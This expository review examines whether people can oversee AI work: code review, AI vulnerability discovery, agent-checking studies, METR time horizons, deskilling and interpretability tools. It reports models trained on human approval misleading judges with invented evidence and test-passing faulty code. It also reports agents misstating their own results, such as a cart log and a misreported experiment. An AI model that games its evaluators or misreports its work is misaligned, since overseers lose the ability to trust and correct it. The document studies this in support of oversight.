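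Comparisons with human code are more useful for judging whether AI has made the reviewer's job harder. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples. The AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive, which should make it easier to read, but it contained more high-risk security flaws. The models it tested are now old. Many Anthropic employees believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026, but this is only their opinion, and their company sells Claude.

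Reviewers may also trust AI code too much, which would be a problem even if they had plenty of time. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research by Ji and colleagues reporting that developers skip critical review of AI output and rate it as more secure than human code, despite evidence to the contrary.

### Human review before AI

Human review was never very reliable at finding security flaws. For an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found them all. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more that did not exist, so their success may partly have come from being more willing to report possible flaws.

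In another experiment, many developers who had missed a security flaw found it once the researchers warned them it was there. These developers had the necessary knowledge but had not thought to apply it. Another 60 participants still could not find it after the warning, and more time for ordinary review would probably not have helped them much.

Adding reviewers does not reliably make code more secure. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* examined 159,254 code reviews from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain vulnerabilities, even after allowing for file size. The extra reviewers probably did not cause the vulnerabilities, since complicated and risky files may attract more reviewers. But files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers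 had experience reviewing fixes for earlier vulnerabilities, which suggests that reviewers' experience matters more than their number.

The best-known failure of code review is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library many websites used to encrypt traffic. A contributor wrote code that did not check a message's stated length against its real length. Another developer reviewed the code and missed the mistake, and OpenSSL released it in March 2012. Until researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2014, an attacker could use it to read pieces of a server's memory, which might include passwords or secret keys. A competent programmer could have understood the mistake and fixed it with a few lines.

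### Old flaws that an AI model found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. People had been reviewing much of this software for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the search worked. The researchers gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified a possible vulnerability, ran the program to test it, and wrote a report if the vulnerability was real. To search more of the code, the researchers ran many copies of the model, each focused on a different file.

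The oldest flaw they describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network, and it arose from two mistakes in how the system handled network messages. The first, a missing check, was normally harmless. The second mattered only if a number met two conditions that seemed to rule each other out. But because of the missing check, an attacker could send a number so extreme that the computer's arithmetic went wrong and both conditions appeared to hold. A reviewer who noticed only one of the mistakes could reasonably have decided that it did not matter.

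Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which handles video in many browsers, phones and streaming services. The mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability when the code was reorganised in 2010. Anthropic says automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem (PiunikaWeb, 2026). FFmpeg's developers thanked Anthropic for sending patches that worked. Carlini and colleagues do not consider this flaw critical, because they think an attacker would struggle to do more with it than crash the program.

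These discoveries are evidence against human review, since generations of skilled reviewers missed the flaws, and for AI review, since a model found them with almost no human guidance. But they do not show what share of flaws human reviewers catch, because the flaws reviewers caught are no longer in the software and a search today can find only the ones they missed. Carlini and colleagues chose heavily audited programs partly because they expected almost all the trivial bugs to be gone already.

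The model also had a different job from an ordinary reviewer, who might spend half an hour on one change. The OpenBSD search was a dedicated search of a whole program and took about a thousand runs. It cost just under $20,000, which is cheap compared with the same amount of expert labour, and also produced several dozen other findings. Nobody knows how many flaws the model overlooked, so the search does not provide a detection rate for AI either.

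The evidence on false alarms is better. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because a separate tool can confirm such an error when the program runs. All 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model reported in the Firefox browser were real. Human experts checked 198 reports from Mythos Preview and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. A person who receives such a report has a much easier task than the reviewers who missed the flaw, because the report shows where to look and how to reproduce the failure.

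Even so, people soon became the constraint again. Carlini and colleagues reported that fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities had been completely fixed, partly because human experts were checking reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. They said they might eventually have to relax the requirement for human checks.

### AI as the everyday reviewer

AI code review is already routine. According to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, and an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before anyone can merge it. The company tested this reviewer on its past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

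This result is encouraging because Anthropic's engineers had already missed these bugs, so catching any of them improves on human review alone. However, Anthropic does not say how often the reviewer wrongly flags sound code, and its usefulness depends heavily on that rate. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, and the reviewer catches a third of them but also flags 5% of the sound changes. Developers would receive about 53 warnings, only three of them real, and might well start ignoring them. If the reviewer flagged only 0.5% of the sound changes, developers would receive about eight warnings, three of them real, and would have good reason to read each one.

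Detection rates also vary with the kind of bug. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions with one planted bug each. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much outside knowledge the bug required. Some bugs were textbook errors, such as a search that stops one item too early. Others only violated the conventions of a particular trade, such as an insurance calculation that divides by 365 when the contract requires the actual number of days. Nothing in the code reveals the second kind of bug, so a human reviewer who knew nothing about insurance would probably miss it too. Each experiment used only five functions, so the exact rates mean little.

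*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at fixing them, and worst at establishing which of its own findings are real. This fits the results from Mythos Preview, where a separate tool could confirm which reported memory errors were real. No such tool exists for misunderstood requirements. AI-written tests are not a full substitute because, according to *Vibe Coding*, they often run and pass but catch fewer faults than human-written tests.

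AI reviewers can therefore take over a growing share of the search for bugs, particularly where someone can confirm a finding by running the program. They do less to help people understand the code. If one model writes a change and another approves it, the code may work even though nobody on the team can explain it. He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

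## Can people tell when an AI's finished work is wrong?

To test whether people can spot mistakes in AI work, researchers give them finished work, such as an answer, a program or a completed online order, and compare their verdicts with the truth. Counts of review comments measure only how much attention people pay, not whether they would notice a mistake. The most useful figure is the share of wrong work that people accept, because someone who approves everything can miss every mistake and still score well overall if most of the work is correct.

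### Training on approval

Training on human ratings rewards whatever the raters like, including answers whose mistakes they overlook. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes mistakes harder to spot. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using a reward that stood in for human approval. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each output, some from before the training and some from after. The training made the outputs more convincing but did not make them correct more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

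Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but after training they supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests the judges thought of, and their programs became harder to read.

Wen and colleagues then tried rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The reward ignored the explanations given with the reading answers, so these explanations were often unconvincing, and judges tended to say they were unsure. That was reasonable, but it suggests that the judges relied heavily on the explanations, and how convincing an explanation is doesn't always match whether the answer is correct.

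The judges had little time, and the models were small even for 2024. Someone with time to read the whole passage could have answered most of the questions unaided, so the experiment shows how training can exploit a shortage of time, but not that the answers were too hard for people to judge. Developers can avoid the problem when work can be checked automatically, but for a legal memo or a research plan, the only reward available is often the approval of a person or another model.

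### Help from a critic

Models can also help people find mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code. For some of the training data, contractors put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The researchers also tested CriticGPT on code with mistakes ChatGPT had made itself. People preferred its critiques of that code to human ones in 63% of cases, and it caught more of the bugs than contractors paid to review code.

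The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, although the critic had been trained to review code. The researchers could confirm the errors, so the raters could probably have understood many of the errors they missed. Similarly, developers in the experiments on security flaws missed a flaw and then found it after a warning.

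But the critic also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good work. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their main contribution was to throw out false alarms. This helps only while people can tell a real bug from an invented one. Debate between two models might help them do so.

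Later research gives no reason to expect that pairing a person with an AI will generally work this well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which such teams did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

### Checking what an agent did

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three small studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser for its user. Its screen shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The user can edit the plan or take over the browser at any time.

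In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company each used an AI agent to run three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine for the pizza task, five of ten for the recipe task and ten of twelve for the aquarium task.

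The aquarium errors were small but changed the answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right total. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the recipe task, the agent usually did not scroll down to the examples in the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible.

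In the pizza task, one participant added two side dishes and read in the log that all three items were in the cart, but the cart contained only two. The log was the agent's own description of what it had done. A record of an action's effect, such as a screenshot of the cart, is better evidence.

None of these mistakes was hard to understand. Anyone who opened the aquarium's website could have looked for the right price. But participants found the display long and repetitive, and several had doubts that they did not follow up on. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website but said "I'm just gonna trust it". Sometimes participants noticed a flaw but accepted the result anyway, as when one was content with five of the six relevant recipes.

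For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays by hand and asked 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, whether the agent's answers were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited text explained the answer, with links to screenshots as evidence. A checklist showed which requirements the answer met and listed the assumptions behind it. Participants could always open the full record.

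| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

About two thirds of the answers were wrong, so someone who rejected every answer without looking would have been right more often than participants who used the flowchart (57%) or the cited text (63%). Participants who used the checklist were right 77% of the time, but each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

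Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." An agent can follow a reasonable plan and still misread a page, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than it shows the misreading. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, may also have contributed.

In the third study, 12 people used a new display that combined the requirements and assumptions with easier access to the agent's steps. They found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no improvement in such a small group. Better displays may still help, because a study this small could easily miss a modest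 gain in accuracy. However, the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to test these displays on wrong answers before trusting them.

The second study used runs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer agents make fewer mistakes of this kind. Their work is safer to accept, but the remaining mistakes are no easier to notice, and may be harder, because people have less reason to look.

### Timing long tasks

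Leading models now take on work that would occupy a skilled person for days, and reading all of it carefully would take a lot of expert time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids most of that reading by relying mainly on tasks whose results it can check automatically. It pays skilled people to do many of the tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to models. It then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. In simplified form, the curve is

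*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply success falls. The remaining number, *h*, is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours completes 75% of tasks that take a person nine hours, and 25% of those that take 81. The horizon does not tell us how long the model itself works, which may be much less.

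*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for models. Going from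 three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Long tasks are expensive to include in a benchmark, even when a program can score them, because someone has to find out how long people take to do them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays at least $50 an hour. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost more than a million dollars, which works out to over $300 an hour for 3,200 hours of work.

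When a task has no checkable answer, an expert has to read every attempt, whereas an automatic test, once written, can score a thousand attempts with almost no further effort. If judging a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it, an expert needs 2.7 hours to judge a 27-hour piece. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, task lengths grow about tenfold in a year, so judging one piece would take 27 hours by the following year. The growth may be slower for work that is hard to score, and AI critics may speed up the reading. But if reading time grows at anything like this rate, experts will have to choose which pieces to read.

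### Work without an answer key

METR has also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than real usefulness. Either way, the researchers could tell better designs from worse ones and saw the designs improve.

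METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. It is not obvious how to mark such a task, but one way is to compare a model's scores with experts' scores for the same arguments. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) describes a test by the nonprofit Redwood Research that does this with over a thousand arguments. If the trend since 2023 continues, Todd expects models to match the experts in the first half of 2028.

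Todd uses this and other evidence to argue that models are improving quickly even at work that is hard to check. The argument is persuasive for models that are still worse than the experts. But this kind of test cannot show that a model has surpassed them, because a model that identified a flaw all the experts had missed would lose points for disagreeing. Hiring more experts would make their average score steadier but would not reveal a mistake they all make.

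Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has tested models on its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff grade the results by hand, using the requirements they would apply to a colleague. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Staff gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a difference that does not show up in Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, where the two roughly tie.

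Work that looks finished can still have serious faults. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra set the models' text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the conclusion might well have believed it. To catch the mistake, someone had to look at how the experiment worked and know that a short limit can produce empty answers.

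This is good evidence that specialists can still find important faults in the work of leading models, but the result is narrower than it sounds. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If Epoch drops the tasks that models can do, models will fail the ones that remain. Its staff's judgment is also the only standard, so work with a fault that they all missed would count as a success. The grading is also slow, and Hong and colleagues say it takes more work than most standard benchmarks. They add that a person still has to find and fix each mistake before the output is usable.

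### Unable to judge, or unwilling to pay

These experiments don't show whether people were unable to find the mistakes or just needed more time, because none of them gave the same people the same work with much more time. Still, most of the failures so far look like failures to check, since a suitable person can recognise mistakes such as a missing ticket price, an invented quotation or a short text limit.

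People can still judge work well when they test the result directly, by looking up a fact, running a program or having a computer check a formal proof, instead of going by whether the explanation sounds right. They can also judge professional work in fields they know. METR's and Epoch's staff could explain what was wrong with a model's plan because they make such plans themselves, while a customer without that background would have to pay someone who has it.

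People may not check work if checking takes too much time or effort. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research showing that when checking is cumbersome, people put less effort into it or spend longer on it than they would have spent doing the task themselves. Six to nine minutes is reasonable for checking a large purchase, but few people will spend that long checking a pizza order. It makes more sense to check a sample of routine work and accept some mistakes. If the work could do serious harm, an organisation can pay an expert to check it or leave the work undone.

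Some judgments can't be checked yet, no matter how much time or money is spent on them. Nobody can say today whether a new line of research, proposed by a person or a model, will succeed in five years. If a model disagrees with every available expert about a philosophical argument, the experts can examine its reasons, but they have no established answer to check them against. People faced such questions long before AI, but they will face them more often as models approach the level of the experts who grade them.

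## Are people losing the skills that checking needs?

By the early 1980s, computers handled much of the routine control of power stations and chemical plants, and the human operators mostly watched. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that this arrangement erodes the skills it depends on. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But operators used to learn both tasks by running the plant themselves, and automation takes that practice away. This leaves them less skilled at taking over, even though the job now requires more skill because something has usually gone wrong by then.

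Skills decay without use, so an operator who once controlled a process smoothly may overshoot the target after months of only watching. Newcomers may never develop the skills, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never have the same skills. Attention can also lapse in people whose skills are intact. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

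Bainbridge also described a problem that practice would not fix, because it comes from the difficulty of the decisions. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

### Learning with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

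The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell what is wrong with code, probably because the programmers without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, against one) and had to fix them themselves. This is worrying for auditing because a reviewer's main job is to find errors.

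The way people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four programmers who only asked for code and pasted it in averaged 39%, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. But these groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions.

A larger experiment in schools avoided this problem by varying the tool. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, describes how Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly a thousand secondary-school students a tutor based on GPT-4. Compared with students who never had the tutor, those with unrestricted access did better in practice but worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints but withheld answers did not have the same harmful effect.

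Coding agents leave people with even less to do than chat assistants do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group built more accurate pages but scored much lower on questions about their own code, even though the agent had shown them each change and summarised its work. Weaker programmers who used the agent built pages as accurate as those of stronger programmers but understood their own pages less well, so nobody could have told from the finished pages alone who would be able to check them.

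These experiments show that AI can slow learning, but not that people who learn with it never become competent. Shen and Tamkin's participants spent about an hour on the study and didn't need to know Trio for their jobs. Someone who used Trio every week might catch up.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and a standard measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspected growths on the screen, then used it on some days and switched it off on others.

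The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 examinations.

A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not be due to AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the second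 period, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. This could be because the doctors had become less careful or because the patients had changed.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial could have missed a modest loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points.

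Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect may be temporary. If so, it was probably a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

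### Rare errors

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, may help explain this result. But we can't tell from this figure how much automation bias contributed, because doctors may also miss errors in messages their colleagues write.

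People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, although they knew the proportion in advance. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. This pattern, which tiredness alone would not explain, suggests that people become more willing to answer "no" when "no" is usually right.

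The majority verdict of seven students missed even more of the rare cells than a single student did, because most students missed them. Rechecking whenever one person objects would catch more, but it would also produce more false alarms.

The same effect can make a reviewer catch a smaller share of errors as an AI improves. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 answers, of which 20% are wrong, and about 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones look odd. The reviewer then has 200 odd-looking answers, 160 of them wrong. Because four out of five suspicions are justified, the reviewer follows up all of them and catches 160 of the 200 errors.

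Now suppose a better model gets only 2% of its answers wrong, or 20 in 1,000. Using the same signs, the reviewer suspects 16 wrong answers and 49 right ones, so about three out of four suspicions are mistaken. A busy reviewer will probably start to ignore the weaker suspicions. If the reviewer then catches 10 of the 20 errors, the share caught has fallen from 80% to 50%, even though the reviewer has lost no skill.

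Users are still better off with the better model, because 10 errors reach them instead of 40. Even if nobody checked its answers, only 20 would. The lower share of errors caught matters more if the remaining errors are unusually harmful, or if an auditor uses the reviewer's findings to estimate the model's reliability. Those findings understate the better model's error rate by half (1% instead of 2%), but the worse model's by only a fifth (16% instead of 20%). Naito cites a related analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who show that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate.

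### Supervising agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make these problems worse, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has their own task to finish, but must also follow the agent's plan, approve its actions and foresee their side effects. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they are approving. People also get less practice at the underlying work and become worse at judging it. If developers then train the agent on these approvals, they may reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would encourage more careless approval.

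This argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that the whole cycle happens. Wen and colleagues showed that training on approval can make mistakes harder to spot, but they did not test whether the judges got worse over time. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on developers' accounts of their own boredom and on brain recordings of people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures how well someone catches an agent's mistakes.

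People may also fail to notice that they no longer understand the work. Osano cites research by Maki that found only a weak correlation between people's confidence that they understood technical material and their measured understanding. A reviewer who wrongly thinks they have followed an agent's explanation has little reason to look further. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who used the agent did notice that they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. A warning about lost understanding probably would not be enough for people like them.

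### Keeping reviewers in practice

One reply is that people check more carefully when they are accountable for the result, but the evidence is mixed. In a 1998 flight simulator study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But making pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect. A company may therefore need to do more than put a reviewer's name on an approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies stop rewarding reviewers for volume and choose reviewers who do not benefit from the approval.

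Companies can also plant known errors in an agent's work and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. A field experiment by Epping and colleagues, on a platform where people label medical images, provides some support for this. One in five of the images was cancerous, and the researchers mixed in others with known answers to give people feedback. When half of these feedback images were cancerous, instead of one in five, people missed fewer cancers among the rest. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. A company could reduce that risk by telling reviewers that some errors are planted and identifying them afterwards. But reviewers would mainly get practice with the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

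Regular work without AI may preserve a wider range of skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper by the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for doctors. Such practice takes time, and Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

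Others reply that some skills are no longer worth preserving. Autopilots moved much of a pilot's work from steering to managing systems. Osano accepts that mathematical ability did not collapse as feared after calculators arrived, because schools put more emphasis on number sense. But Osano argues that calculators were safe because students learned the basics first and calculators did one narrow job reliably. Generative AI attempts almost every part of the work, and its mistakes can be persuasive.

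How much a lost skill matters depends on what the checker has to do. People can check some answers, such as a completed sudoku, without being able to produce them. But Osano points out that judging whether an equation is the right model of a problem takes nearly as much competence as choosing it. In programming, a reviewer can forget the exact form of a command without much harm, but still needs to debug, read code and understand concepts when an AI writes the code. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested those skills rather than code-writing, and the group that had used AI did worse.

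None of these studies followed people whose job is to audit AI. A three-year study of endoscopists that Pedersen and colleagues cite found no decline in unaided detection, but doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. The falling comment rates in code review are also inconclusive, since they could reflect a heavier workload rather than weaker skills. A better test would ask auditors to find a comparable set of planted flaws without AI every year, and compare those who normally rely on AI with those who don't. Even a short test of this kind is hard to run. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of the participants told to work without AI used it despite an explicit warning.

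## Can researchers find problems by looking inside a model?

An auditor who can't tell from a model's answers whether something is wrong with it might still find out by examining the computation behind them. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each list passes through a series of layers, which read its numbers and add to them. Neurons do much of the adding. Each neuron calculates a single number, called its activation, and adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the list in proportion to it. People also call the numbers in the list "activations".

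Researchers have several tools for working out what these numbers stand for, and the tools support quite different claims about a model.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A probe is the simplest tool. Suppose an auditor wants to detect requests for help with a crime. The auditor collects a few thousand requests, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs the model on them and saves its activations at one layer. The next step is to fit the formula

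*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* gives a weight to each number in the list, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Fitting means adjusting *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the harmful requests and low for the others. The model itself doesn't change. Finally, the auditor tries the probe on requests that played no part in the fitting.

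If the probe works on those, the activations contain information about harmfulness. But the model may not use that information, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, notes. To find out, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A probe also measures only the concept that somebody chose and labelled, so it can't find a problem nobody has thought of.

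Sparse autoencoders are meant to help with that. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary that it learns. Its first half turns the list of activations *x* into a much longer list *f*, in which most numbers are zero and none is negative. Its second half turns *f* back into an approximation of the original list, *x̂*. Training minimises

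‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every feature in use, by an amount that depends on λ. The loss is therefore usually lowest when the autoencoder uses a few features that each account for a large part of *x*. Without the penalty, it could reproduce *x* by using thousands of features at once, and the result would be no easier to interpret than the original. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

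Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find evidence that a recognisable pattern is present when a model reads a certain text. If they strengthen the pattern and the output changes accordingly, they also have evidence that it affects the model's behaviour. But they have no labels for any internal activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Rare concepts are especially likely to be missing, because they barely affect the average error that the autoencoder is trained to reduce. This is a problem for auditors because a model might plan sabotage only very rarely.

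An attribution graph traces how a model got from one prompt to one answer. Researchers first train a replacement for the model's neurons that works with dictionary features. They run the prompt, note which features are active, and hold fixed the part of the computation that moves information between tokens. One feature's direct effect on another is then its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. They discard the weak connections, group and label the remaining features, and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

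For example, Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed an intermediate step for Texas, and when the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the model, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model worked out this answer in two steps and had not just memorised it. It is weaker evidence about how the model answers other questions, because each graph covers a single prompt. Anthropic also says that a graph only "partially" reveals the steps, even for that prompt.

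### Explanations that misled people

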